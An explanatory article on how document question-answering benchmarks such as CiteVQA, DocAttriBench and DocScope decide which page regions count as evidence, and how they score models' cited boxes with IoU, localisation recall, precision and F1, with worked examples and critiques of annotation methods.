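# Measuring Whether a Model's Cited Evidence Supports Its Answer: Overlap Recall, Judged Relevance and Joint Accuracy Scores

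## The task: an answer, its citations and three separate questions

Document question answering means answering a question from the contents of a document, such as a contract, an annual report or a scientific paper. In its cited form, the system returns a written answer with references to the places in the document that support it, so that a person can check the answer against them. The systems are multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. They usually receive the document as a series of page images, so the input includes tables, charts and layout as well as words.

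Most earlier tests of such systems scored only the answer. A model can score well on these tests while citing the wrong page, or the wrong table on the right page. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring method) published in 2026 also score the citation.

### From cited text to boxes on a page

Law shows most plainly why it matters whether a cited source supports an answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal queries to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely asserted that a source supports a statement, so a true statement counted if it was cited to a source that does not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Westlaw's tool, for example, stated that a paragraph in the Federal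 Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain deadlines jurisdictional, but no such paragraph exists. The study tested the products of spring 2024, so these rates are no guide to current ones. Whoever files a brief is still responsible for its citations, and courts have already sanctioned people who did not check them.

In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to financial auditing and evidence-based medicine, where a conclusion must be traceable to a specific place in a specific source. They base this on how such work is done and do not measure any harm. The argument still seems right, because an auditor cannot sign off on even an accurate figure without finding it in the accounts.

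Work on the problem began with plain text. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) traces it through GopherCite, a 2022 system trained to back its answers with verbatim quotes, and ALCE, a 2023 benchmark that scores citations automatically. A citation to text can name a passage or quote words that software can look up. Page images are harder to cite because a bar in a chart may have no words to quote, and a page number may not be enough to identify the right table if the page has three with the same row labels. Researchers therefore turned to marking regions. VISA, a 2025 system, supports its answers with boxes drawn on page screenshots, and the benchmarks of 2026 adopted the same form of citation.

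CiteVQA, one of the three most important benchmarks here, has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs in English and Chinese. The PDFs average 40.6 pages. The model receives one or more whole documents and must return an answer with a box around each paragraph, table, figure or note that the answer is based on.

*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) contains about 237,000 single-page document images and 296,000 question-answer pairs. Most are for training, and 10,535 questions are set aside as a test. In the main test, the model sees one page and must return an answer and the box around the layout element that supports it.

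For *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,124 questions about 273 PDFs averaging 51.3 pages. Human annotators supplied the answers and the evidence. The model being tested must return the relevant pages, the regions on those pages, the facts it took from them, and a final answer.

### What the model receives and what it returns

A citation can be coarse or fine. A page citation gives only a page number. An element citation identifies one complete unit of the layout, such as a paragraph or a table. It is usually written as a bounding box, or box, which consists of a page number and the coordinates of a rectangle's top left and bottom right corners.

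The prompt that Ma and colleagues give to every model requires it to cite complete paragraphs, tables, images or notes. The model may not cite part of a paragraph or a single row of a table, or draw one box around a whole page. A table's caption or footnote needs its own box. Each piece of cited evidence needs a tag with its box directly after it, but steps of pure arithmetic need no tag. The model must count pages from 1 in file order, ignoring printed page numbers, which is easy to get wrong in a report with a preface numbered in Roman numerals.

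Coordinates run from 0 to 1000 both across and down the page. They are proportions, so a box's coordinates stay the same when the image is resized. This is useful because Ma and colleagues had to shrink the pages for models with less room for input. For example, a US letter page scanned at 150 dots per inch is 1,275 pixels wide and 1,650 high. On that image, a box from (100, 200) to (900, 400) runs from pixel 127.5 to 1,147.5 across the page and from pixel 330 to 660 down it. DocScope uses a scale from 0 to 1, so the same box is (0.1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.4).

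The sample boxes in the CiteVQA prompt appear to have their horizontal and vertical coordinates swapped. The box for a table caption is 14 units wide and 306 high, although captions are usually wide and short, and the other sample boxes have similar proportions. A model that copied the swapped order would miss its target even if it had found the right evidence.

Marking the output also requires a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct, and an LLM judge, which is a second language model with written marking instructions. The judge compares the model's answer with the reference. Models answer in free prose, so an exact string match would reject correct answers that are worded differently. For example, "$170/hour" and "a rate of 170 dollars an hour" should both pass. A judge that can read images can also grade how well crops of the cited regions support the answer.

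### Right rates, wrong table

Ma and colleagues print in full a case that shows what can go wrong. The question is what the hourly rates for the Technical Lead and the Programmer would be if the parties to a service contract used every one-year extension it permits. The reference answer lists five extensions, with successive hourly rates of $170, $176, $182, $188 and $194 for the Technical Lead and $147, $152, $157, $162 and $167 for the Programmer. All ten figures are in one table headed "Contract Optional Years", which is the evidence the benchmark requires.

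Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both models from early 2026, got all ten figures right. Gemini's citations include a box around the correct table. GPT-5.4 correctly wrote that the rates come from the "Contract Optional Years" table in Appendix A, but the box it cited contains a different pricing table, which lists $145 where the answer has $170.

| | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
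| Answer score (Ans), 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Localisation recall (Rec), 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance score (Rel), 0 to 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer score is the judge's grade for the answer against the reference, and here it is the same for both models. Localisation recall is the share of the required elements that the cited boxes match closely enough. The only required element here was one table, which GPT-5.4 missed. The relevance score is the judge's grade for how well the contents of the boxes support the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 1 because it cited a table of other rates from the same contract, which is on topic but lacks the needed figures. Strict Attributed Accuracy combines the other scores into a single pass or fail, and GPT-5.4 fails.

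This kind of mismatch between a model's words and its box occurs repeatedly. Liu and colleagues looked at responses in which Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, had produced no usable box when asked for one. Usually the model had answered the question and then described the location by page number, section title or table name.

### Correct, supported, used

A reader of GPT-5.4's response might ask whether the rates are correct, whether the cited table supports them, and whether the model got them from that table. Almost any combination of answers is possible, but the questions are easy to confuse because in a good human citation the answer to all three is yes.

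Correctness is a relation between the answer and the reference answer. The citation plays no part in it, and GPT-5.4's ten rates are correct.

A cited region supports an answer if the answer follows from what a reader can see in the crop alone. GPT-5.4's box does not meet this condition. How the model arrived at the rates is irrelevant to this test. Whether the benchmark's annotators marked the region is also, strictly, irrelevant, because the same fact can appear in several places in a document. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey report in which the figure of 92% of voters appears four times, in a chart and in the running text on page 7 and in another chart and sentence on page 34. The annotators had marked only the chart on page 7, but a box around the sentence on page 34 supports the answer just as well. In the paper's test sample from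 MMLongBench-Doc, an older benchmark of long PDFs, 19.5% of the questions had at least one such exact copy outside the marked evidence.

A model used a cited region if its answer depended on that region. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, explain the difference between use and support with a question about the capital of Germany. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that states that Berlin is the capital. The answer is correct and the document supports it. But the model may have known the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed. Its output would be identical to that of a model that had relied on the document. A model can also draw on a document and cite it, but write something that the document does not contain, which is use without support.

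GPT-5.4 probably used the right table in the contract case, because ten exact rates are hard to guess, the model named the table correctly, and the table it boxed has other numbers in it. This is an inference, and none of the four scores measures what the model used. Finding out what an answer depended on takes a different kind of test, such as changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes.

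### Four combinations

Setting use aside for the moment, correctness and evidence give four possible outcomes for any question.

| Answer | Evidence | Example | Marked on the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Gemini-3.1-Pro on the contract | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | GPT-5.4 on the contract | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | A model boxes the right chart and misreads a bar | Incorrect |
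| Wrong | Wrong | Qwen3-VL-8B on the niobium dioxide question | Incorrect |

Another example from Ma and colleagues is a question about how much an energy gap in niobium dioxide widens between two states. The correct answer is 0.40 minus 0.14, or 0.26 electronvolts. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, answered 0.20 using the values 0.54 and 0.34, whose source is unclear, and cited irrelevant regions.

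A model can cite the right evidence and still give a wrong answer because it misreads the evidence or reasons badly. Feng and colleagues examined nearly 200 faulty responses by hand. When the model had found roughly the right region but stated a wrong fact, 76.5% of the errors were misreadings of material such as tables, charts and scanned text. Sometimes the evidence was usable throughout, but the model misunderstood the question or made a calculation error. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model can also accurately cite a document that is wrong, and careful reading would not prevent that error.

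Answer accuracy combines the first two rows of the table. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but one cites the right evidence for 75 of those answers and the other for only 20. Both score 80%, although a reader who checks sources can confirm far more of the first model's answers. Answer accuracy doesn't show how often a right answer comes with wrong evidence, which Ma and colleagues call attribution hallucination. Such answers are common. In DocScope, GPT-5.4 did best of 18 models on this point, yet it backed only 29% of its correct answers with a complete chain of pages, regions and facts, which is a stricter requirement than one correct box.

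Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of wrong answer, but that probably matters less to a careful reader. Someone who receives a wrong rate with a box around the right table will open the table and see the right rate. But when GPT-5.4's correct rates come with the wrong table, a careful reader will either reject a correct answer or search the contract themselves, which is the work the citation was meant to save. A reader who doesn't check still gets the correct rates this time, but has learned to trust a box that was wrong.

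In the third row, "right evidence" must mean the region that the reference answer depends on, which someone has to identify before any model sees the question. It cannot mean evidence that supports the model's answer, because that answer is false.

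## How benchmarks decide which evidence is required

Benchmark makers use either software or people to decide which evidence is required. CiteVQA and DocAttriBench use software, and both hide part of the document to see how that affects the answer. DocScope relies on people to draw boxes around the evidence by hand. Every overlap score compares a model's boxes with these reference boxes, so a model that cites the true source loses marks if the reference box is in the wrong place.

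### From a PDF to an evidence package

Ma and colleagues begin with MinerU2.5, a layout parser that divides each page into elements and records each element's page number, bounding box and text. Every box that can later count as required evidence comes from this step, so annotators don't have to decide where a paragraph or table ends.

Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, then searches the parsed document for related elements and gathers them into an evidence package. Its instructions are to include at least five relevant elements, covering at least two types and two pages. A table must come with its title and footnotes. In 22% of the final questions, the evidence comes from more than one PDF.

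A model writes each question only after the evidence has been collected. Ma and colleagues turned real questions from existing datasets into templates with blanks, including 138 for finance. One finance template asks for an adjusted figure, such as adjusted EBITDA, calculated from a reconciliation table. The model picks a template that suits the evidence, fills in the blanks and writes the answer. Every question therefore has evidence behind it, but because it is made to suit the document, it might be one a reader would never have asked.

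A strong model then checks whether the package is enough to answer the question. It receives crops of the elements, screenshots of the full pages they come from, their text, and an explanation of how they lead to the answer. The benchmark keeps the question only if this model answers correctly. Since the model doesn't see the rest of the document, a pass shows that the answer is somewhere on those pages. It is weaker proof that the boxed elements are enough by themselves, because the model also sees the full pages and is told how to reach the answer.

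The next filter drops any question that Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a large open model, answers correctly without a document. This removes questions answerable from common knowledge, but as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out that another model saw one of these public PDFs in training. Feng and colleagues ran the same kind of blind test for DocScope with six leading models from three companies, which should catch more questions that need no document.

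### Masking one element at a time

A package can contain more evidence than is needed to answer the question. To find the crucial evidence, Ma and colleagues mask one element at a time and give the rest of the package to a strong model. If the model no longer answers correctly, they label the masked element crucial. Otherwise, the element stays in the annotations as supplementary evidence. The finished benchmark has 2,969 crucial elements for 1,897 questions, or about 1.6 per question.

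The rule works as intended on the earlier niobium dioxide question, which asks for the difference between two values. If each value appears in only one passage of the package, masking either passage makes the subtraction impossible, so both passages are crucial.

Suppose a question asks for a company's revenue, and the package gives the figure in both a table and a paragraph. If either is masked, the model can still find the figure in the other. Neither is therefore crucial, although the answer needs one of them. Ma and colleagues discard any question for which no single element is crucial, so they would discard this one.

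A short piece of set reasoning shows what the rule picks out in general. Call a set of elements sufficient if a model can answer from it, and assume that extra elements never hurt. Removing an element loses the answer only if no sufficient set can do without that element. So:

crucial evidence = the elements that all sufficient sets have in common

This common part may not itself be sufficient. For example, a question might need facts A and B, where B appears in two elements, B1 and B2. The sufficient sets are {A, B1}, {A, B2} and {A, B1, B2}, which share only A. The question stays in the benchmark with A as its only crucial element, so a model that cites A alone gets full localisation recall without citing any evidence for B.

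The opposite error occurs when a fact also appears outside the package. The masking trial uses only the package, so if Gemini-3-Flash collected one copy of a fact and missed another 20 pages later, the collected copy counts as crucial. A model that cites the other copy then gets a recall of zero, even though its evidence is good.

| Where the two copies are | What masking labels crucial | Result |
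|---|---|---|
| Both in the package, and the question needs nothing else | Nothing | The question is discarded |
| Both in the package, and the question needs another fact too | Only the other fact | The question stays, but requires too little |
| One in the package, one elsewhere in the document | The copy in the package | The question stays, and citing the other copy earns no recall |

The discarded questions are probably mostly simple ones about facts that a document repeats. In an annual report, these are headline results such as net profit, which may appear in the highlights, the chairman's letter and the accounts. Ma and colleagues don't report how many questions were lost this way. Yuan and colleagues found exact copies in a different benchmark, which suggests that repetition is common.

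The remaining questions tend to ask about details that a document gives only once. This helps scoring because each such detail has one correct location, but CiteVQA probably has too few of the figures people look up most often. It is unclear whether this makes the benchmark harder or easier. A fact that appears only once in 40 pages is harder to find, but a model is less likely to lose marks for citing a legitimate copy.

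A model can also fail a trial by chance rather than because of the mask. If this happens in 5% of trials, then in a package of five dispensable elements, the chance of labelling at least one of them crucial is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Repeating each trial would reduce this chance, but Ma and colleagues mention no repeats.

### Measuring the loss in probability

De Grandis and colleagues replace this pass-or-fail trial with a graded one. They start with questions and answers from existing datasets and discard those that involve several pages or evidence boxes. Docling, another layout parser, divides the page into elements. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rewrites short answers as full sentences. In a manual check of 200 rewritten answers, 4.5% contained invented details, mostly slight changes to names or titles.

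The same small model then supplies the measurement. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Here the model doesn't have to produce an answer. It receives the known answer, and the software reads off how probable each token was, given the question, the page image and the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities P₁ to P_N:

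perplexity = exp( −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_N) / N )

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 4 means that it was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The attribution score of an element is the rise in log perplexity when the element is masked:

score = log(perplexity with the element masked) − log(perplexity of the full page)

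Take an invented answer of two tokens, on a page with a table and a caption.

| Masked element | Probability of token 1 | Probability of token 2 | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.18 | – |
| Table | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.54 | 1.10 |
| Caption | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.06 |

The top score must be at least 0.1 and must exceed the next score by at least 0.1. The table has the highest score and easily meets both conditions, so it becomes the evidence. A minimum of 0.1 is low, since it means that the typical probability per token (the geometric mean) fell by about 10%.

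If a paragraph on the page repeated the value, masking the table might lower the second probability only from 0.9 to 0.85. The score would be 0.03, and DocAttriBench would drop the question. DocAttriBench therefore also loses questions about repeated facts, in this case deliberately, because De Grandis and colleagues want each answer to have one unambiguous box. Copies on other pages don't create ambiguity, since the model being tested sees only one page.

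The margin rule does not apply to 8,324 of the 10,535 test questions (79%). These come from VISA, VisualMRC and LongDocURL, which already had evidence boxes. De Grandis and colleagues kept a question from these datasets if its existing box scored above 0.1, whatever the runner-up scored. An exact copy of the evidence on the page would still push the box's score towards zero, but a question can be kept if its box scores 0.40 and a partial copy scores 0.35.

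These older boxes needed screening. One part of VISA was built by choosing a box first and then asking a model to write a question about it. De Grandis and colleagues inspected 100 of these examples and found 23 in which the box did not match the question and answer.

Three annotators checked the automatic labels by marking the evidence for 100 random items from each source, keeping every valid box when there were several. For DocVQA, an older dataset of scanned pages, the automatic labels agreed with the annotators on 98.9% of the items that passed the filter. Agreement falls to 88.0% if an item also counts as wrong when its original answer contained invented content. On LongDocURL, the stricter figure was 74.6%.

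In a trial with a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, agreement on the VISA items rose from 57.8% before filtering to 88.1% after it. Masking often picks the wrong element, and the thresholds remove many of those cases.

De Grandis and colleagues also tested whether the chosen regions were sufficient and necessary, using 1,600 test questions and two models. They masked everything except the evidence to test sufficiency, only the evidence to test necessity, and a random region of the same size as a control. The first three rows below give the average change in log probability per token, compared with the full page.

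| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence visible | +0.061 | +0.107 |
| Evidence masked | −0.914 | −0.714 |
| Random region masked | −0.232 | −0.178 |
| Share of questions where masking the evidence lowered the probability | 98.8% | 88.9% |

A change of −0.914 multiplies the typical token probability by 0.40, while the random mask multiplies it by 0.79. As evidence that the masked regions are necessary, the Qwen column is close to circular, because the same model selected these regions on the basis that masking them lowered the probability. InternVL2.5-8B took no part in the selection, so its 88.9% is more reliable. In the remaining questions, about one in nine, hiding the supposed evidence did not make the answer less likely.

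This objection applies less to the sufficiency result, because the selection never tried a region alone. With only the evidence visible, the answer became slightly more probable on average, presumably because the page contained less distracting content. For some individual questions, though, the region may still not be enough.

### Boxes drawn by people

People can mark evidence without depending on what a particular model needs, but they often disagree about its boundaries. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark for finding and using information in professional documents, the boxes that different annotators drew had a mean IoU (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.497. The average ranged from 0.443 for French physics documents to 0.615 for English pharmaceutical ones.

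Annotators may choose the same evidence but draw different boxes around it. If one person boxes a whole table and another boxes only its top half, the IoU is 0.5. That is also the usual pass mark, so one annotator's box would often fail when scored against another's.

Unclear boundaries may also lower models' scores. In *ViDoRe V3*, Gemini 3 Pro's F1 (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.208 on pages where annotators agreed well, with a mean IoU of at least 0.7, compared with 0.065 on the full set. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 0.311 on those pages and 0.089 on the full set. Some of the difference may be because pages that annotators agree on are easier. Both models still missed most of the evidence on those pages, so unclear boundaries explain at most part of their low scores.

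Stricter rules make human boxes more consistent. For *SciEGQA*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators divide the pages of 80 scientific papers into regions before anyone wrote a question, so that nobody could fit a box to an answer. A region had to be the smallest area that made sense by itself, such as a table with its title and notes. Two people worked on each paper independently, and a third reviewed any pair of boxes with an IoU below 0.9. Subject experts then wrote questions that a reader could answer completely from regions the experts selected.

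All this takes a lot of work, which is why the benchmark has only 80 papers, compared with CiteVQA's 711 documents. Yu and colleagues also built a much larger training set automatically. Human reviewers accepted 91.8% of a sample of 500 questions from it, compared with 93.4% for the manual benchmark. This suggests that careful automation comes close to the quality of careful manual annotation, though both produce some errors.

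Human annotators can also miss copies of the evidence. DocScope's 13 annotators spent about 260 hours marking evidence. They could then check their work against a Gemini model's output, and two senior colleagues reviewed everything. Feng and colleagues later had four reviewers examine 150 cases from three models' responses, each apparently a page that the model treated as evidence but the annotators left unmarked. In 4 cases (2.67%), the page contained indispensable evidence. In another 16 (10.67%), it contained a duplicate that supported the answer equally well. The rest were irrelevant or misread. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee a unique minimal set of evidence for long documents.

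People disagree even when comparing finished boxes. When they judged whether models' boxes covered the DocScope evidence fully, imprecisely or not at all, their agreement on 190 items was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Ma and colleagues use the ViDoRe figure to argue for parser boxes, because MinerU gives nearly identical boundaries each time it processes a document. Repeatable boundaries can still be wrong, but there is some independent evidence that MinerU's are correct. Liu and colleagues ran Docling, which shares no lineage with MinerU, on 440 of the CiteVQA PDFs. For 87.8% of the crucial elements, Docling produced a block that matched at an IoU of 0.5 or more.

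Another version of MinerU matched only 88.2%, so the boundaries are less fixed than the argument implies. A parser also determines only where a table ends, so the masking trial is still needed to identify which table the answer requires.

### Checking CiteVQA's annotations

Ma and colleagues had several experts with PhD-level training rate 200 random items from 0 to 5. The experts gave an average of 4.91 for the quality of the crucial evidence, 4.43 for the answers and 2.97 for difficulty. With an average of 4.91, at most nine of the 200 items could have scored 3 or lower for evidence quality. But the experts were rating whether the evidence supports the answer, so a question could score 5 even if another table in the document contains the same information as the crucial one and isn't marked as evidence.

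A training experiment provides indirect support. Ma and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 automatically labeled examples from their pipeline and another on 5,000 examples with human boxes, all from the *ViDoRe V3* documents. On about 400 new questions with human boxes, the first copy reached an F1 of 78.8 for locating evidence and the second reached 81.0. The automatic labels were therefore nearly as useful, even with fewer examples. However, both copies were trained on worked solutions from a Gemini model, which were kept only if Gemini's boxes overlapped the annotated ones. This filter would have removed many faulty annotations.

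Liu and colleagues later checked all 987 single-document CiteVQA questions before running their own experiments. They found more problems and kept 719.

| Reason for dropping a question | Questions |
|---|---|
| PDF unavailable or invalid | 117 |
| Annotated pages missing from the file | 4 |
| Annotated text not at the annotated place | 131 |
| Document differs from the annotated version and could not be verified | 16 |
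| Total dropped | 268 |

The 117 PDFs are missing because CiteVQA distributes links to the documents instead of the files, and some links no longer work. The 131 mismatches are more worrying, since they make up 15% of the 866 questions for which the file and pages were available. Liu and colleagues extracted the text under each reference box and compared it with the annotated text, without looking at any model's output. Scanned pages with no readable text don't seem to explain the mismatches, because the documents dropped for mismatches had slightly more extractable text than those kept.

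The expert audit suggests that most of these boxes were correct when they were made. If 15% of the evidence had been plainly wrong, about 30 of the 200 audited items should have scored badly, and the average could not have been 4.91. More likely, many of the PDFs changed after annotation, though nobody has shown this, and the audit also covered questions on several documents. The cause makes little difference to anyone running the benchmark today. A model that cites the right paragraph in the current file can miss a reference box made for an earlier version.

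The 719 verified questions are a safer basis for comparison. They resemble the full single-document set in question type and number of crucial elements, with a slightly smaller share of Chinese questions (46% instead of 50%). No equivalent check exists for the 910 questions that involve several documents.

### Gemini as builder and contestant

CiteVQA uses models such as Gemini-3-Flash to gather the evidence, write and check the questions, and run the masking trials. Gemini models also take the first two places on its joint score, with Gemini-3-Flash second.

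This could favour Gemini in at least two ways. A question was kept only if the checking model could answer it, so questions that Gemini misreads may be missing, while those that only its rivals misread remain. The required evidence also reflects what one Gemini model grouped together, and another Gemini model may be more likely than its rivals to cite the same evidence.

Simple favouritism doesn't explain the results. GPT-5.4 has the highest answer score, so the first effect can't be large. Gemini-2.5-Pro ranks well below GPT-5.4 on the joint score, so belonging to the Gemini family is not enough to score well, although Gemini-2.5-Pro is an older generation than the model that built the questions. Any Gemini advantage could also come from the input format, because Gemini models received the PDFs directly through Google's own interface, while the others received page images, in many cases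 shrunk.

On DocScope, where people marked the evidence, GPT-5.4 located regions better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reverse of their order on CiteVQA. This is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because Feng and colleagues score regions only on pages the tested model has already found, and they use a model as judge instead of an IoU threshold.

Gemini's part in building CiteVQA is a reason to doubt the exact size of its lead, and perhaps the order at the top, but not to think that the other models' wrong citations were right. A direct test would be to rebuild a few hundred questions from the same PDFs with another company's model and see whether Gemini still comes first.

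## How overlap with the required evidence is scored

Once a benchmark has reference boxes, software can score a model's citations by comparing the position of each cited box with the reference boxes, ignoring their contents. The same boxes always get the same score, whereas a judge model's grades can vary. However, a cited box can fail because of its size or position even when the answer is visible inside it.

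### Intersection over union

The basic measure is intersection over union, or IoU. For a cited box and a reference box on the same page:

IoU = area the two boxes share / area they cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. The area of the union is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus their overlap, which would otherwise count twice.

On CiteVQA's 1000 by 1000 grid, a table that runs from (200, 400) to (800, 600) has an area of 600 × 200 = 120,000. If a model draws a box of the right size but 50 units too low, the two boxes overlap by 600 × 150 = 90,000. Together they cover 120,000 + 120,000 − 90,000 = 150,000, so the IoU is 90,000 / 150,000 = 0.60. CiteVQA counts an IoU of at least 0.5 as a match.

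| Cited box | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 50 units too low | 90,000 | 150,000 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Right size, 70 units too low | 78,000 | 162,000 | 0.48 | No |
| One correct row, 20 units high | 12,000 | 120,000 | 0.10 | No |
| The whole page | 120,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.12 | No |

The single row fails even if it contains the exact figure in the answer. Citing only the row breaks the instruction to cite complete tables, but a person checking the figure might well prefer it. Failing the whole page is more justified, because the reader still has to find the table. However, a box around the whole page passes if the required element fills at least half the page, as a very large table can.

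Some studies report the average IoU without a pass mark. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs* (Chen, Giovannini and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language models on a dataset of invoices, forms and similar documents, using only questions whose answer fits in one box. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average IoU of 0.031, although its written answers scored 0.737 out of 1 for similarity to the reference text.

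An average gives partial credit but is hard to interpret. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the boxes were perfect and half missed completely, or that every box was half right. Many of the reference boxes in this dataset are also very small, surrounding a short piece of text such as a date, so a box one line too low shares no area with the reference and scores 0, the same as a box at the other end of the page. In the examples Chen and colleagues print, however, the boxes were far from the reference. They also point out that one reference box per question is not enough when an answer draws on several regions.

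### The 0.5 threshold

The pass mark of 0.5 comes from object detection, which means finding objects such as cars and people in photographs. The PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly competition held from 2005 to 2012, accepted a detection if its IoU with the reference box was above 0.5. The organisers deliberately chose a low threshold because the right box for an irregular shape, such as a person with outstretched arms, is partly a matter of opinion. The evaluation for COCO, a larger image dataset from 2014, averages results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives more credit to boxes that closely match the reference. For document citations, Liu and colleagues call 0.5 the published standard and use it to keep their results comparable with others.

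Most paragraphs and tables are close to rectangular, so the original reason for a low bar is weaker here. But documents contain many very thin elements, for which 0.5 is strict. Suppose a box has the right size, with height h, and a model places it s units too high or too low. The width cancels out:

IoU = (h − s) / (h + s)

To reach a threshold t, the shift can be at most:

s = h × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

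At t = 0.5 this is h/3, so a box shifted by a third of its height has an IoU of exactly 0.5. The table above is 200 units high, so its box can be up to 66.7 units out of place, or about 19 millimetres on a US letter page. The sample table caption in CiteVQA's prompt is 14 units high, so its box can be up to 4.7 units out of place, which is 1.3 millimetres, or about five pixels on a page image 1,024 pixels high. A shift of 10 units gives the table an IoU of 0.90 and the caption an IoU of 0.17.

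Horizontal and vertical errors add up. If a box is shifted by the same fraction of its width and height, that fraction can be at most about 18%, because the remaining overlap must be at least two thirds of the element. A box that is too big has more room for error because it can have up to twice the element's area. The box around the table could extend 64 units beyond it on every side, and the box around the caption, which is 306 units long, could extend 6 units.

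These differences affect CiteVQA scores because the benchmark's crucial evidence includes some captions and footnotes, each with its own box. A model whose boxes were all off by the same small amount would match most tables but miss most captions.

### One box around two paragraphs

A model may draw one box around two neighbouring paragraphs when the answer depends on both. That box cannot have an IoU above 0.5 with both paragraphs.

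If a box has an IoU above 0.5 with paragraph A, the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. The area they cover together is at least the area of the box, so A fills more than half of the box. By the same reasoning, if the box also has an IoU above 0.5 with paragraph B, then B fills more than half of it. A and B don't overlap, so the box can't have an IoU above 0.5 with both.

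A merged box could reach exactly 0.5 with both paragraphs only if they had equal areas and filled the box with no gap between them. Printed paragraphs almost never do, so in practice a merged box can match at most one of them.

Suppose the paragraphs have the same width, with heights of 120 and 60 and a gap of 10. The merged box is 190 high, so its IoU is 120/190 = 0.63 with the first paragraph and 60/190 = 0.32 with the second. If both paragraphs are 90 high, the IoU is 0.47 with each, and the box matches neither, although it contains every word of both.

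The same proof works with the roles reversed. If a model splits a table into two boxes that don't overlap, the boxes cannot both have an IoU above 0.5 with the table.

### Localisation recall

Ma and colleagues compute localisation recall, the share of crucial elements that a model's boxes match, separately for each question:

Rec = crucial elements whose best cited box has an IoU of at least 0.5 / all crucial elements

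For each crucial element, the software calculates the IoU with every cited box and keeps the highest value. If the best values for three elements are 0.72, 0.55 and 0.31, two of the three pass and the recall is 0.67. The recall does not reflect that 0.55 is a much looser fit than 0.72, or that 0.31 is closer than a complete miss.

A box can match only an element on the same page of the same document. If a model gives the wrong page number for an element, it scores 0 for that element even if the coordinates are perfect. Liu and colleagues chose to score each box on the page the model named rather than correct page numbers first.

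For most questions, recall can only be 0 or 1, because 505 of the 719 questions that Liu and colleagues verified have one crucial element. With two elements, it can also be 0.5. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.5 on the niobium dioxide question because its boxes matched only half of the crucial elements, even though its answer was correct and the judge rated its cited evidence 4 out of 5.

A model's overall recall is the average of its scores on individual questions, so the more elements a question has, the less each one counts. A model that misses one of three elements still scores two thirds on that question, but a model that misses the only element scores zero.

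### Page recall, precision and F1

Ma and colleagues report three further citation scores. One of them, page recall, measures what share of the pages containing crucial evidence the model cites, regardless of where on the page it places its box. This separates models that cannot find the right page from those that find it but miss the relevant element.

Precision is the share of cited boxes that match annotated evidence:

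Prec = cited boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 with some annotated element / all cited boxes

Precision counts supplementary evidence as well as crucial evidence, so citing a helpful but unnecessary element does not lower it. CiteVQA has an average of 2.57 annotated elements per question, about one more than the average number of crucial elements. A model that cites no boxes gets a precision of 0.

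F1 combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × Prec × Rec / (Prec + Rec)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

Suppose a question has three crucial elements: two paragraphs on page 4 and a table on page 9. A note on page 9 is supplementary. The model cites five boxes.

| Cited box | Best IoU with an annotated element | Counts towards recall | Counts towards precision |
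|---|---|---|---|
| First paragraph, page 4 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the second paragraph, page 4 | 0.35 | No | No |
| A heading, page 4 | 0 | No | No |
| The note, page 9 | 0.70 | No | Yes |
| A chart, page 12 | 0 | No | No |

Recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/5, which gives an F1 of 0.36. Page recall is 1 because the model cited both page 4 and page 9, even though it never cited the table.

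CiteVQA calculates F1 for each question and averages the results, so the overall F1 can be lower than both the overall recall and the overall precision. Gemini-3.1-Pro has a recall of 66.0%, a precision of 59.9% and an F1 of 58.9%. Calculating F1 directly from the overall recall and precision would give 62.8%. The averaged F1 is lower because on some questions one of the two scores was high and the other low.

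The precision formula in the paper apparently differs from the one in CiteVQA's released software. Liu and colleagues, who follow the released scorer, report that it divides the number of annotated elements matched by the number of boxes cited. If a model draws three slightly different boxes around one table and all three match it, the published formula gives 3/3 and the released one gives 1/3. The released formula can exceed 1 if one box matches two annotated elements.

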